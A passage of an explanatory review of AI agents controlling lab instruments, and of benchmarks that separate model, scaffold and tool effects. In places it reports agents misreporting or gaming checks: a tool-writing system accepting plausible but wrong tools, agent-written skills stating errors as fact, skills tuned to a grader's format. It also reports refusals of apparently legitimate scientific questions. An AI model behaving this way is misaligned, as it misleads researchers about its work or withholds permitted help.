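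Claude next worked on preventing the failures. Twelve settings that affect one another determine how quiet and stable the lock is, and a specialist usually adjusts them by eye. Claude tried about 12,500 combinations, recalculating the noise at every frequency after each change. If a combination broke the lock, the system undid the change. The settings Claude chose reduced the remaining noise by a factor of five. The lock had dropped about 1.6 times an hour before tuning, a rate equivalent to about 30 drops in 19 hours, but it did not drop during a 19-hour test afterwards.

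QuEra then compared Claude's settings with a specialist's, using a separate instrument that Claude could not influence. The two performed equally well at nearly all frequencies, but the specialist's settings left a strong resonance near 220 kilohertz, which Claude's suppressed about a thousandfold. One measure of the laser's spread in frequency fell from 58 to 21 kilohertz. Because the instrument was independent, this is better evidence than a score the agent had optimised directly, although the comparison was with only one specialist's work.

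Working unattended, Claude later found settings for a second wavelength in one night, a job that usually takes weeks. This is probably the best sign that using Claude saves time, since the team could reuse the safety limits and measurements from the first attempt.

### Why the agent leaves a script behind

Claude wrote and tested the program that now restores QuEra's laser. The program is an ordinary deterministic script and doesn't contain a language model. Anthropic describes a similar test in which Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect. Claude then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

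One reason to use the script is that it can react in a fraction of a second, while a model would have to read each measurement and write a reply. The script also costs little to run and is easy to inspect. Because it follows the same rules every time, its behaviour in 700 trials is useful evidence of how it will behave in the next one, whereas an agent that reasoned afresh about each fault might respond differently.

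However, a script can't work out how to respond to a fault its author never considered. Claude explored hundreds of cases, so such a fault is less likely than with the earlier script, but a worn part or a replacement sensor could still cause one. QuEra's program checks the wavelength before it reports success, so an engineer or an agent can take over if that check fails.

noze's *Model Hardware Standard* describes the agent's purpose in all four of the published pilots as producing a script that then runs without it. That is a little too neat. QuEra's tuning procedure still has Claude in the loop, although the company plans to turn it into a separate program. At the University of Washington, a doctoral student, Zihao Song, used MHS to have an agent supervise qPCR, a procedure that copies a DNA sequence through repeated cycles of heating and cooling. The agent watches the signal from the copies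 grow and stops the run at the right moment. A fixed threshold could probably do this for routine samples, but an agent may be useful when the curves look odd.

### Foam at Genentech and other pilots

Researchers at Genentech tried MHS on the BCA assay, where an agent had to coordinate a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. The samples foamed, which can disrupt pipetting and scatter the light that the plate reader measures. The resulting errors might look like faults in the code, and Claude treated them as software bugs. According to Anthropic, the researchers had to guide it to recognise that the problem was physical and needed a physical fix.

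Rewriting the code could have removed the foam only by changing how the robot handled the liquid, for example by making it pipette more slowly. Once people know about the problem, they can put a warning in a tag for the next agent. A camera might also help, but the agent would have to know that bubbles matter. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude has learned about the physical world through text and images, and that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

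Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to measure dose-response curves, which show how a substance's effect changes with its concentration. The agent made a series of dilutions and measured each one, using a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras. These were connected to three computers with incompatible interfaces. The experiments ran about three times faster than before.

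Part of that gain presumably came simply from connecting the machines. A conventional program that moved each plate as soon as it was ready would also have saved time, once written. Measuring what the agent and MHS each contributed would require running the same dilutions with such a program, and with an agent that had only the manufacturers' own interfaces.

At Janelia, Virginie Ruetten used MHS to unify control of a microscopy rig that had previously required seven vendor programs with no shared interface. This may be more valuable than any gain in speed for a biologist who wants to spend time studying sleep rather than managing software.

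These early reports all come from the standard's developer and the partners it invited, who have a stake in the result. They are more believable than a list of successes because they include the foam and the interventions by QuEra's specialist. They are useful evidence of what is possible, but they can't show how often a laboratory that adopts MHS will succeed.

### Gemini and the growth reactor

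In the same month, Google published *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers connected Co-Scientist, a multi-agent system built on Gemini, to a semi-automated reactor for chemical vapour deposition, a process in which hot vapours react on a surface and leave a thin layer of solid. The recipe specifies settings such as the temperatures, the gas flows and the length of each stage. A small error can produce thick clumps instead of a film, or nothing at all.

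The researchers wanted to grow single layers of three semiconductors: molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and all three materials grew at the first attempt. According to TechFeed, writing such recipes used to take days, and Gemini also controlled the equipment directly.

People still supplied much of what made this possible. The reactor was already semi-automated, so software could operate its controls before Gemini began. Gemini also needed to know the laboratory's constraints, and somebody had to load the samples by hand. Gemini contributed the recipe and the instructions for carrying it out. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a strong model doesn't need a ready-made library of recipes for these materials, but it doesn't show that a model can work without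 an interface to the machine.

The choice of materials also made the task easier for Gemini. Researchers have been growing all three for years, and the model's training data probably included many published recipes. Adapting one to an unfamiliar reactor still takes skill, and a student might need several attempts. But the crystals from the fast method were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes, and Samuel Schmidgall, the lead author, doesn't know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

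Schmidgall and colleagues also gave Co-Scientist the harder problem of finding a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of very thin, layered materials that usually require a hazardous etching step. Co-Scientist needed much more help with this task. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the reactor produced a layered material that resembled the target in important respects. They haven't yet confirmed its atomic structure, so it may turn out to be something else.

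*Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) describes a laboratory where people and Gemini 3.5 Flash divide the work of building an instrument interface. The devices and their arrangement change with each experiment, so the control code has to change too. People give the model each device's functions, specifications and communication protocol, along with the Python commands that operate it. The model turns the aim of the experiment into a plan that lists the devices, the order of steps, the settings and the waiting times, and then writes the control code. Once someone has validated a plan and its code, the laboratory saves them for reuse.

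In this arrangement, people write the commands for each device, which seldom change, and the model writes whatever changes with each experiment. A developer who wrote a fixed tool for each complete experiment would have to start again whenever somebody moved a furnace or added a sensor.

Agents can also make the decisions between experiments when the work is slow enough. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had agents run 18 experiments on an automated system that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. Automated laboratories usually leave such decisions to an optimiser, a program that searches for the settings with the best score and gives no reasons. These agents instead kept a written explanation of how the process worked and revised it after each result. They found that crystals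 begin to form abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C.

An optimiser might have found the same range in a similar number of runs, but it would have returned only the best settings. A researcher who wanted to lower the temperature a little to save energy wouldn't have known that the crystals could suddenly stop forming.

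## Separating the effect of the model from that of its tools

QuEra's program recovered the laser in 99.3% of trials, but that figure doesn't separate the contributions of Claude, MHS and the specialist who stopped Claude when it went wrong. Most scores for agents have the same problem because they depend on the model, the scaffold, the tools and the tasks.

LatchBio ran several models in more than one scaffold on its single-cell tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16 of 63 runs in Claude Code and 13 in Pi, an open-source scaffold. GPT-5.4 did better in Pi, passing six runs compared with two in OpenAI's Codex. Differences this small could be chance, but LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 4.6 points higher in Pi on a set of shorter tasks. The company attributes such differences to the scaffolds' instructions, such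 as whether they include directions to plan the work and check the answer.

A single score also averages over different skills. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, by acribbs, distinguishes between running a workflow with tools that somebody else has named, choosing the tools, and judging what the results mean. An agent that quietly does the wrong thing can get about the same average as one that reliably does the right thing.

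### Crossing models with toolsets

The best way to separate the two effects is to run every model with every toolset on the same tasks, several times each, under the same limits. Comparing the toolsets under one model then shows what the tools add for that model. DFT-Agent Bench was a small experiment of this kind, with two models and two toolsets.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran a much larger one, though they varied the scaffold and not the domain tools. They put five open-weight models in five scaffolds and ran each pair three times on 107 medical tasks, which makes 8,025 runs. They then split each average score y into parts:

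y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's deviation from it, and β is the scaffold's deviation. The interaction γ is the difference that remains when a scaffold suits one model better than another, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. The sum of each part's squares gives its share of the total variation.

The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and no scaffold was best for every model and task. For example, Gemma 4 26B scored 0.49 on questions about long patient histories with one scaffold and 0.77 with another. All five models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and those larger models may depend less on the scaffold.

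The same arithmetic can be applied to tools, and the result shows how misleading a share of variance can be. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials and the life sciences, with and without a collection of 1,780 scientific tools. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of tasks solved completely.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
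|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 41.3% | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 35.9% | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 32.6% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| Pixtral 12B | 7.8% | 7.2% | −0.6 |

If Shen and colleagues had tested only GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the choice of model would account for about 90% of the variation among the four scores and the tools for 7%. With Claude Sonnet 4 in place of GPT-4o, the model would account for 31% and the tools for 67%, although the tools and tasks are the same. Including a very weak model makes the choice of model look more important, so the number of points a named model gains with the tools is usually more informative than a share of the variation.

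Stronger models mostly gained more from these tools, whereas differences between models narrowed in VirBench once every agent had gget virus. This is probably because gget virus does nearly the whole job in one call, while most of Shen and colleagues' tasks take at least four steps, and a weak model can easily lose track between them. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41.3%.

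Models in the "without tools" condition couldn't run code either, so the gains reflect both the scientific tools and access to a Python interpreter. Shen and colleagues also discarded tasks that four leading models got right more than half the time, and kept only those that an agent could solve with the tools. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are several releases behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

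### Tasks that need the tool

A comparison of toolsets also depends on whether the tasks need the tools. *ToolGate* (2026) generated 500 questions meant to require FEniCSx, a program that solves the equations of physics numerically. A script could reproduce the answers to 478 of them. *ToolGate* then tested a model on those 478 without the software and excluded 343 that the model didn't consistently get wrong. Nearly three quarters of the 478 therefore didn't reliably need a simulation.

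A benchmark that kept those questions would make the software look less useful. The 128 questions that passed all the checks have the opposite bias, since the team selected them partly because the model failed without the software. They are good for testing how well an agent uses FEniCSx, but they can't show how often a scientist would need it.

An agent may also ignore a tool it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that looked perfect until an agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The paper recommends recording tool use for every task and warns against dropping tasks after seeing which side won, because that can turn a neutral result into a favourable one.

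When the tools are laboratory instruments, researchers can separate measurement from analysis. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), agents attempted 37 tasks with the full laboratory set-up, then the analysis alone, using data files collected in advance and no instrument tools. The researchers compared the analysis scores for each task in nine configurations. If an agent analyses the supplied data well but does badly in the full experiment, the problem probably isn't its knowledge of the analysis.

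### Three models and two scaffolds in Corral

Ríos-García and colleagues claim that the underlying model matters far more than the scaffold, based on more than 25,000 runs on the Corral benchmark in eight domains. Some tasks were fairly routine, such as running a molecular simulation or building a model of a crystal surface. Others required the agent to test competing explanations, for example to identify a molecule from its spectra or to work out which ions were in a solution.

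The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and is more than two years old, while the other two models came out in the second half of 2025. Each model ran in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. With ReAct, the scaffold must extract the tool requests from the model's written reasoning, while in structured tool calling they arrive separately through the model's API.

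To measure ability, the researchers gave the models separate quizzes on knowledge and reasoning in each domain. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In this method, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

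They then used these abilities, together with the domain, the scope of the problem, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions, to predict success on the agent tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the length of the descriptions for 0.1%. These percentages leave out any differences in success that the statistical model could not account for. The quizzes are also an imperfect guide to success on the tasks. Claude and GPT-OSS both scored 31% on reasoning about spectra, but Claude identified 23% to 42% of the molecules and GPT-OSS 3% to 7%.

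Corral didn't test how much domain tools matter, so the 1.5% isn't evidence that they matter little. Ríos-García and colleagues treat tools as part of the environment, so every agent in a given environment had the same ones. If a domain had a bad tool, all the agents would do worse, and the loss would be part of the 30.1%. In the harder microscope tasks, the researchers both removed a tool for improving images and gave the agent less guidance, so the effects of the two changes are mixed together.

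Scaffolds had a large effect on one model, which the 1.5% figure doesn't show. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks at the easiest scope, and a simple average over all 17 combinations of domain and scope.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5: ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: structured | GPT-4o: ReAct | GPT-4o: structured | GPT-OSS: ReAct | GPT-OSS: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building crystal surfaces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
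| Predicting material properties | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Planning syntheses | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Identifying molecules from spectra | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GPT-OSS failed every surface task in one scaffold and solved every one in the other. Formatting errors probably explain the difference, since 41% of its runs contained malformed responses, compared with 0.5% of Claude's, and the researchers added no automatic repairs. Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better on average with ReAct.

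None of the eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues tried includes a term for this interaction between model and scaffold. Applying Wang and colleagues' formula to the six averages in the bottom row attributes 77% of the variation to the model, 5% to the scaffold and 18% to the interaction. This rough calculation leaves out differences between tasks, and most of the interaction comes from GPT-OSS. The model is still the largest factor, but the scaffold and the interaction together account for nearly a quarter of the variation, close to the result in medicine.

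### Evidence that agents ignore

Corral's results also show why a good tool may not help. In one run, Claude asked a tool for molecules with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20 candidates, including the right one. It then guessed structures one at a time without going back to the list. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and never revised a belief in 71%.

These failures don't always lead to a wrong answer. The rate of ignored evidence was 82% in routine workflows, where agents scored best, and 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses. An agent can safely skip much of a simulation's output, but a chemist identifying an unknown molecule can't ignore a contradictory peak. The analysis covers only runs with ReAct, so the rate may differ with other scaffolds.

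The researchers also tried starting an agent partway through an earlier successful run. When the task was to predict material properties, one or two steps from that run were enough to raise the success rate. For spectra and ions, the agent needed nearly the whole solution before the help made much difference. This suggests that a written procedure would help more with routine work than with problems where each result should change the next step. However, the two scaffolds were deliberately simple, and each agent could call the model only 20 to 40 times per task. A scaffold that forced the agent to compare its answer with every measurement might do better.

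### Larger scaffold effects in other fields

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears much more sensitive to its scaffold in software engineering than in Corral. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), its score on a set of software repairs fell from 68% to 34% when researchers moved it from SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software engineering, to a general one.

Other comparisons found a larger effect from the model than from the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers eight models and four scaffolds, and the range across models was 5.2 times the range across scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where results spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models with one scaffold.

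These results are compatible because some pairs of scaffolds differ more than others. Two polished coding agents give a model much the same abilities. SWE-Agent has its own commands for viewing and editing code, so replacing it with a general scaffold also removes some domain tools. Researchers who report a "scaffold effect" should therefore say which tools changed along with the scaffold.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold can also change which model performs best within a single benchmark. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold and finished last of three models in another. Each score in that study is based on only 15 tasks, so one or two tasks can change the ranking.

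Stronger models may depend less on their scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software repairs depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds, found mixed evidence. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds when the pass mark was 0.8 (a rank correlation of −0.73), but not when full marks were required (+0.16). A strong model seems to complete most of a task in any scaffold, but one missed step, such as giving the right units, can still make the answer wrong.

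### Corral's earlier emphasis on tools

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper from the same group, used an earlier version of Corral and seems to draw nearly the opposite lesson. It tested agents in four environments and found that success depended critically on how well the available tools matched the task. It concluded that scientific agents may need as much expert work in tool design as people had hoped to avoid.

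The two papers agree that choosing between ReAct and structured tool calling makes little difference on average. Their findings on tools differ because the 2025 paper examines which tasks agents succeed at, given the tools on offer, while the 2026 variance analysis examines which agents succeed when all of them have the same tools. A good match between tools and task can strongly affect which tasks succeed without adding to the differences between models. ChemToolAgent's large gains on specialised tasks and losses on exam questions also fit the view that this match matters.

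The papers suggest different remedies. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) argue that progress has to come from training models to reason better. This is reasonable for an agent that has the right answer in a list and ignores it, but less convincing for an agent that has no suitable tool.

The 2025 evidence also has a weakness. It uses embedding similarity, which turns texts into lists of numbers and calculates how close they are, to measure how well a tool matches a task. But a task whose wording resembles a tool's description may simply be easy. A stronger test would give the same agent the same task twice, once with a well-matched tool and once with a poorly matched one.

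### The same biology with and without code

*Same Biology, Different Scores* describes a more direct way to separate knowledge from tool use. Its benchmark, DISSECT (2026), has nine biology tasks, including pairs that test the same scientific content with and without a requirement to run code. A model that fails both versions probably lacks the knowledge, while better tools might help one that fails only the version with code.

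Some models scored near the maximum without code and close to zero when they had to use it. The models' ranking could also change, and access to code could lower scores on tasks that depended mostly on reasoning. Anyone who saw only the scores with code might have concluded that the models didn't know the biology.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only two pairs of tasks. They tested several frontier models, but current models are much better at programming, so the drop may well be smaller now. Some models also refused a question when a tool interface was present but answered it without the interface, so safety rules may explain part of a low score.

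### The same commands in a simpler form

*Automating Android Build Repair* (Son, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has one of the cleanest comparisons of a shell with domain tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to fix Android apps that wouldn't build, meaning that the code couldn't be turned into a working app. One version of the agent had a shell, while another had three functions instead, which built the app, ran other commands of the build program and switched the Java version.

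The functions only passed on ordinary shell commands and returned the same output, so they gave the agent no new information about its errors. With a limit of 30 model calls, the agent fixed 54.3% of the apps with the shell and 74.0% with the functions. With both, it fixed 70.7%, which is about six fewer of the 184 test cases than with the functions alone. That difference could be due to chance.

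Son and colleagues suggest that function calls were easier for the model to write than commands, and that having fewer options kept it on task. Some of the benefit of a scientific interface may likewise come from simpler choices rather than from the expertise built into it. That part of the benefit seems the most likely to disappear as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and current agents handle a shell much better. But skill with a shell won't solve a problem like a missing record in a virus database, because it can't reveal a convention that nobody has written down.

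### Training a model to use scientific tools

A model can also learn to use tools during training, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of the tools. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on records of successful tool use in their environment. Its score with tools rose from 23.4% to 30.1%, and its score without them from 18.4% to 23.3%. Someone comparing models would attribute both gains to the model, although the first depends partly on having the tools.

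Training the model on tools from one science also improved its scores in others. Training only on physics tools raised its overall score to 28.2% and improved its results in chemistry, materials and the life sciences. Training only on chemistry tools gave the same overall score and raised the life sciences score from 24.1% to 31.2%. But training on generic tools, such as web search, file operations and calendars, lowered the model's score by 4.9 points to 18.5%.

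Shen and colleagues conclude that models learn habits from scientific tools, such as checking constraints and keeping numbers precise, that are useful across disciplines. But the physics and chemistry tools belong to the same environment and report errors in the same way, so the model may partly have learned how that environment works. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a consistent finding that models trained on one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Testing the physics-trained model on chemistry tools from a different environment would help distinguish the two explanations.

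The result may also not apply to large models. An eight-billion-parameter model has limited capacity, and narrow training can easily damage its existing skills, as happened to the specialised materials models in MatTools. The leading models of late 2026 have had far more training with many kinds of tools, and a few thousand extra examples of calendar use would probably not make them worse at chemistry.

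### What a full comparison would cost

Settling the question for science would require testing current models in all three settings: weights only, a general computer and a domain interface. MolClaw did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With four models, 100 tasks and five attempts per task in each setting, the full experiment would take 6,000 runs. At $43 a run, the average in BixBench3, it would cost about $258,000. Short tasks are much cheaper, and Corral's main runs cost an estimated $7,500 in fees for the two commercial models. But researchers most need to know whether an interface helps with long analyses, and newer models would probably be available before those tests were finished.

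## Who writes and maintains the interfaces

Building and maintaining a domain interface takes a lot of work from people who understand both the software and the science. If agents could do this work, scientists would still need the interfaces but wouldn't have to write them by hand. Agents can already write much of the code, but somebody still has to check it and keep it working.

### From a paper's code to a tested tool

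Miao, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Agent*, automated the writing of interfaces for research papers that come with code. One of their examples is AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how changing a single letter of DNA affects gene activity. To use it directly, a biologist has to install the software, set up an access key and learn what its many parameters mean.

Paper2Agent runs on Claude Code and starts by finding and reading a paper's code. One agent installs the software. A second picks out the useful operations and writes a wrapper for each, which is a function with labelled inputs that calls the original code. A third runs the wrappers on example data, compares the output with the reference results, and repairs the code until they match. The system then locks the working versions and puts them on an MCP server, with written instructions for longer analyses. A laboratory could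 also save the same scripts and instructions as a skill.

For AlphaGenome, this produced 22 tools in about three hours on a laptop, without human help. Miao and colleagues then asked Claude Code 30 questions with definite answers, 15 from AlphaGenome's tutorial and 15 new. It answered all 30 correctly with the tools. With only the code repository, it answered nine of the tutorial questions and 12 of the new ones correctly. The test is small, and because the models date from 2025, current ones would probably do better with the repository alone.

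A wrapper can work correctly and still leave the scientific question open. Miao and colleagues asked the agent which gene explains the link between a particular DNA variant and cholesterol. It chose *SORT1*, while the AlphaGenome paper had emphasised *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*. The agent cited *SORT1*'s high score of 0.99982, but *CELSR2* and *PSRC1* both scored 0.99998. It also gave a better reason, that *SORT1*'s protein helps secrete cholesterol-carrying particles, but a geneticist would have to judge how much weight to give it.

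*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, built on GPT-4o, that wrote correct tools for 12 of 15 mostly medical tasks. The system stopped revising a tool once the model judged the tool's output plausible. Without the benchmark's separate tests, a user might not have known which three tools were wrong.

### Where the known answers come from

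Someone has to supply the known answers that a tool is tested against. In *SKILLFOUNDRY*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had agents turn documentation, code, notebooks and papers into 286 skills. The agents tested a skill on synthetic data when real data were unavailable or expensive. Such a test shows that the skill accepts the right inputs and gives stable outputs, but not that its method suits the question.

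The skills still helped. One was for scDRS, which combines genetic studies with single-cell data to find the cells involved in a disease. Without the skill, Biomni often left out the parameter that filters the data, so scDRS scored noisy genes. With the skill, Biomni's average error against an expert analysis fell from 0.11 to 0.02. Two of three runs matched the expert's scores exactly, but only one of the three met all the specialists' criteria for the full analysis.

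In a second test, agents labelled the cell types in heart tissue. An agent-written skill raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex from 68.5% to 82.9%. SpatialAgent, which has tools curated by experts, reached 87.1%. But it also used an outside reference dataset, so its lead may not come from the experts' tools.

Practice with feedback can improve a skill further. In *ScienceCUA*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills from the manuals of six scientific programs, including the molecule viewer ChimeraX. The skills raised GPT-5.5's average success rate from 51.4% to 57.2%. Agents then practised on 108 other tasks with automatic marking, revised the skills after failures, and kept a revision only if it worked in a fresh run. With the revised skills, GPT-5.5 reached 65.8% on the original test, a larger gain than the manuals had produced.

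When the researchers audited the existing benchmark they used for the final test, they revised 37 of its 169 tasks, including 12 with errors in the task or its expected answer. If an agent revised its skills to match a wrong answer, the skills would get worse. So even experts who don't write any of the tool still have to decide which answers to trust, how close a result must be to count as correct, and which cases the test should include.

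### OpenAI's field report

Agents can also repair the scientific software that an interface would call. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight such efforts, mostly in biology. It also cites a study of 98 tools for analysing biological data, in which 57.1% failed when someone followed the installation instructions and 27.6% wouldn't install even after manual fixes.

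The table shows six of the projects.

| Software | What the agents did | Reported result | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry, which predicts what immune cells can detect | Replaced an ageing machine-learning library | Existing trained models still work | Predictions for 315 cases agreed with the old version |
| STAR, which matches RNA reads to a genome | Rewrote over 20,000 lines in another language | 99.8% to 99.9% agreement | Comparison with STAR on 10,000 yeast reads |
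| RustQC, for checking RNA data | Combined 15 tools into one program | 15 hours 34 minutes cut to 15 minutes | Comparison with the old tools' numbers |
| HelixForge, for inserting test mutations | Moved the work to a graphics processor | About 60 times faster | Accuracy of the inserted mutations |
| hifiasm, which assembles genomes | Sped up the slowest parts | 25.1% less time on synthetic data, 14.7% on human data | Quality limits set in advance |
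| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA reads | Removed repeated calculations and copying | 31% less time | Identical output, byte for byte |

The teams reported these figures themselves, and OpenAI, which sells one of the agents, collected the projects after they had finished. These examples show what is possible but not how often such projects fail. The old time in the RustQC comparison is also the total for tools run one after another, so a laboratory that ran them in parallel would save less waiting time.

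Agents worked best when they had an exact target. In HI.SIM, the new output had to be identical to the old, so an agent built its own checks and needed almost no help after the first prompt. In the other seven projects, people defined success and investigated the differences.

The STAR rewrite shows how much work this can take. The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement because several bugs overlapped and fixing one made other tests fail. The developers then let them add debugging output to STAR and tolerate temporary failures, and the agents got past the problem by tracing single reads through both programs. They also repeatedly wrote "greater than or equal to" where STAR had "greater than". Running the new program inside a real analysis pipeline then exposed further errors, including a fixed offset that doubled the reported average quality of the reads.

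Better models made some of this work possible. In early 2025, one of MHCflurry's developers spent a week with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, ported one component and gave up. In early 2026, two newer agents that took turns writing and reviewing code finished the whole migration in under two months.

OpenAI nevertheless concludes in its 2026 announcement that "long-term stewardship remains essential". Rewrites that take little effort can split a program's users between several similar versions, with too few experts to check any of them properly. When a contributor rewrote FastQC, a tool for checking sequencing data, its original author didn't want the rewrite to replace it. The contributor transferred the improvements to the original, which became three times faster too. STAR no longer had an active maintainer, so the open-source community scverse took on the new version. The developers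 of that rewrite have a rule that says "don't build it if you aren't prepared to support and maintain it".

### Claude Science

Anthropic has written many of the interfaces for its own models. Its *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app, released in beta on 30 June, that gives existing general models more than 60 curated skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and cheminformatics. A coordinating agent uses these, and a reviewer agent checks citations, numbers and figures. A laboratory can also save its own pipeline as a skill, which later sessions load automatically.

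Anthropic evidently thinks its models work better for scientists with this help. Its view is informative because the company knows its models well and could have sold the general coding agent alone. But a company might also add connectors to save users time or attract partners, even if the model could manage without them. Anthropic's announcement includes no comparison of the same model with and without the skills.

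The early reports have the same limitation. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, told Anthropic that some genetic analyses took about a tenth of the usual time, and his group validated the results independently. He was comparing this with the group's earlier way of working, so an agent with only a shell might have saved much of the same time.

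In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed Francis and two other scientists who had used the app. They liked its speed and its record of each step, and all three planned to keep using it. Francis found that the app often suggested the same next steps the team had in mind, plus a few more. But it refused to answer some questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours on biosecurity grounds.

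Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute used the app to write literature reviews and found that the team had to check for occasional mistakes. The app also couldn't read papers behind paywalls, and Lecoq thought it needed to get better at judging the quality of a study. More connectors could give it access to those papers if publishers agreed, but judging a study's quality depends more on the model.

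### How much skills help

The best measurements come from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 87 tasks with and without human-curated skills, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The 14 natural-science tasks gained the most, from 42.0% to 70.8%, while software engineering gained only 11.6 percentage points. Training data probably contains far more about ordinary programming than about, say, processing a hydrology dataset, which may explain the difference.

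The 29-point gain is probably an overestimate. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Some of the most useful skills also explained the file format that the automatic test expected, which helps an agent pass the test more than it helps a scientist. Someone had also chosen the right skills for each task in advance. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore treat results with hand-picked skills as an upper bound in *SkillBuffBench*. They are testing current models on materials science and biology tasks where the agent has to find the right skill in a library, but haven't yet published results.

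Unlike with gget virus, the gain doesn't clearly shrink as models get stronger. GPT-5.5 gained 16 to 20 points, depending on the scaffold, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the weakest models, gained four. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points, compared with 11.1 for Opus 4.7 in the same scaffold. That difference could be an early sign of a decline or just chance. Newer models have come out since.

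Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In three combinations of model and scaffold, the agent wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those, and its pass rate was 8 to 12 points lower than without skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills, and sometimes they contained errors presented as fact. Writing down information already in the model is unlikely to add much. The agents in SKILLFOUNDRY and ScienceCUA worked from existing documentation, which may explain why those projects' results seem to differ. SKILLFOUNDRY's agents also tested every skill before keeping it, while ScienceCUA's tested only the later changes to their first set.

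Making a skill longer doesn't necessarily help either. In SkillsBench, short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. Results were worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because the skill prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a similar problem in software repositories, where some skills conflicted with a project's existing conventions.

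Large libraries also take up space in the model's context. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes K-Dense's open library of 163 skills. The skill descriptions take up 7.1% of a 200,000-token context window before the agent opens any skill. K-Dense hasn't measured whether the library improves results.

### One tested tool or a fresh solution each time

A tool pays for itself if it saves enough per run, over enough runs, to cover the cost of building and maintaining it. The break-even number of runs is

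N = (B + U) / [(c₀ − c₁) + (p₀ − p₁)L]

Here B is the cost of building and testing the tool, and U is the cost of upkeep over its life. A run costs c₀ without the tool and c₁ with it. The probability of a wrong answer is p₀ without the tool and p₁ with it, and L is the average cost of a wrong answer. If the denominator is zero or negative, the tool never recovers its cost.

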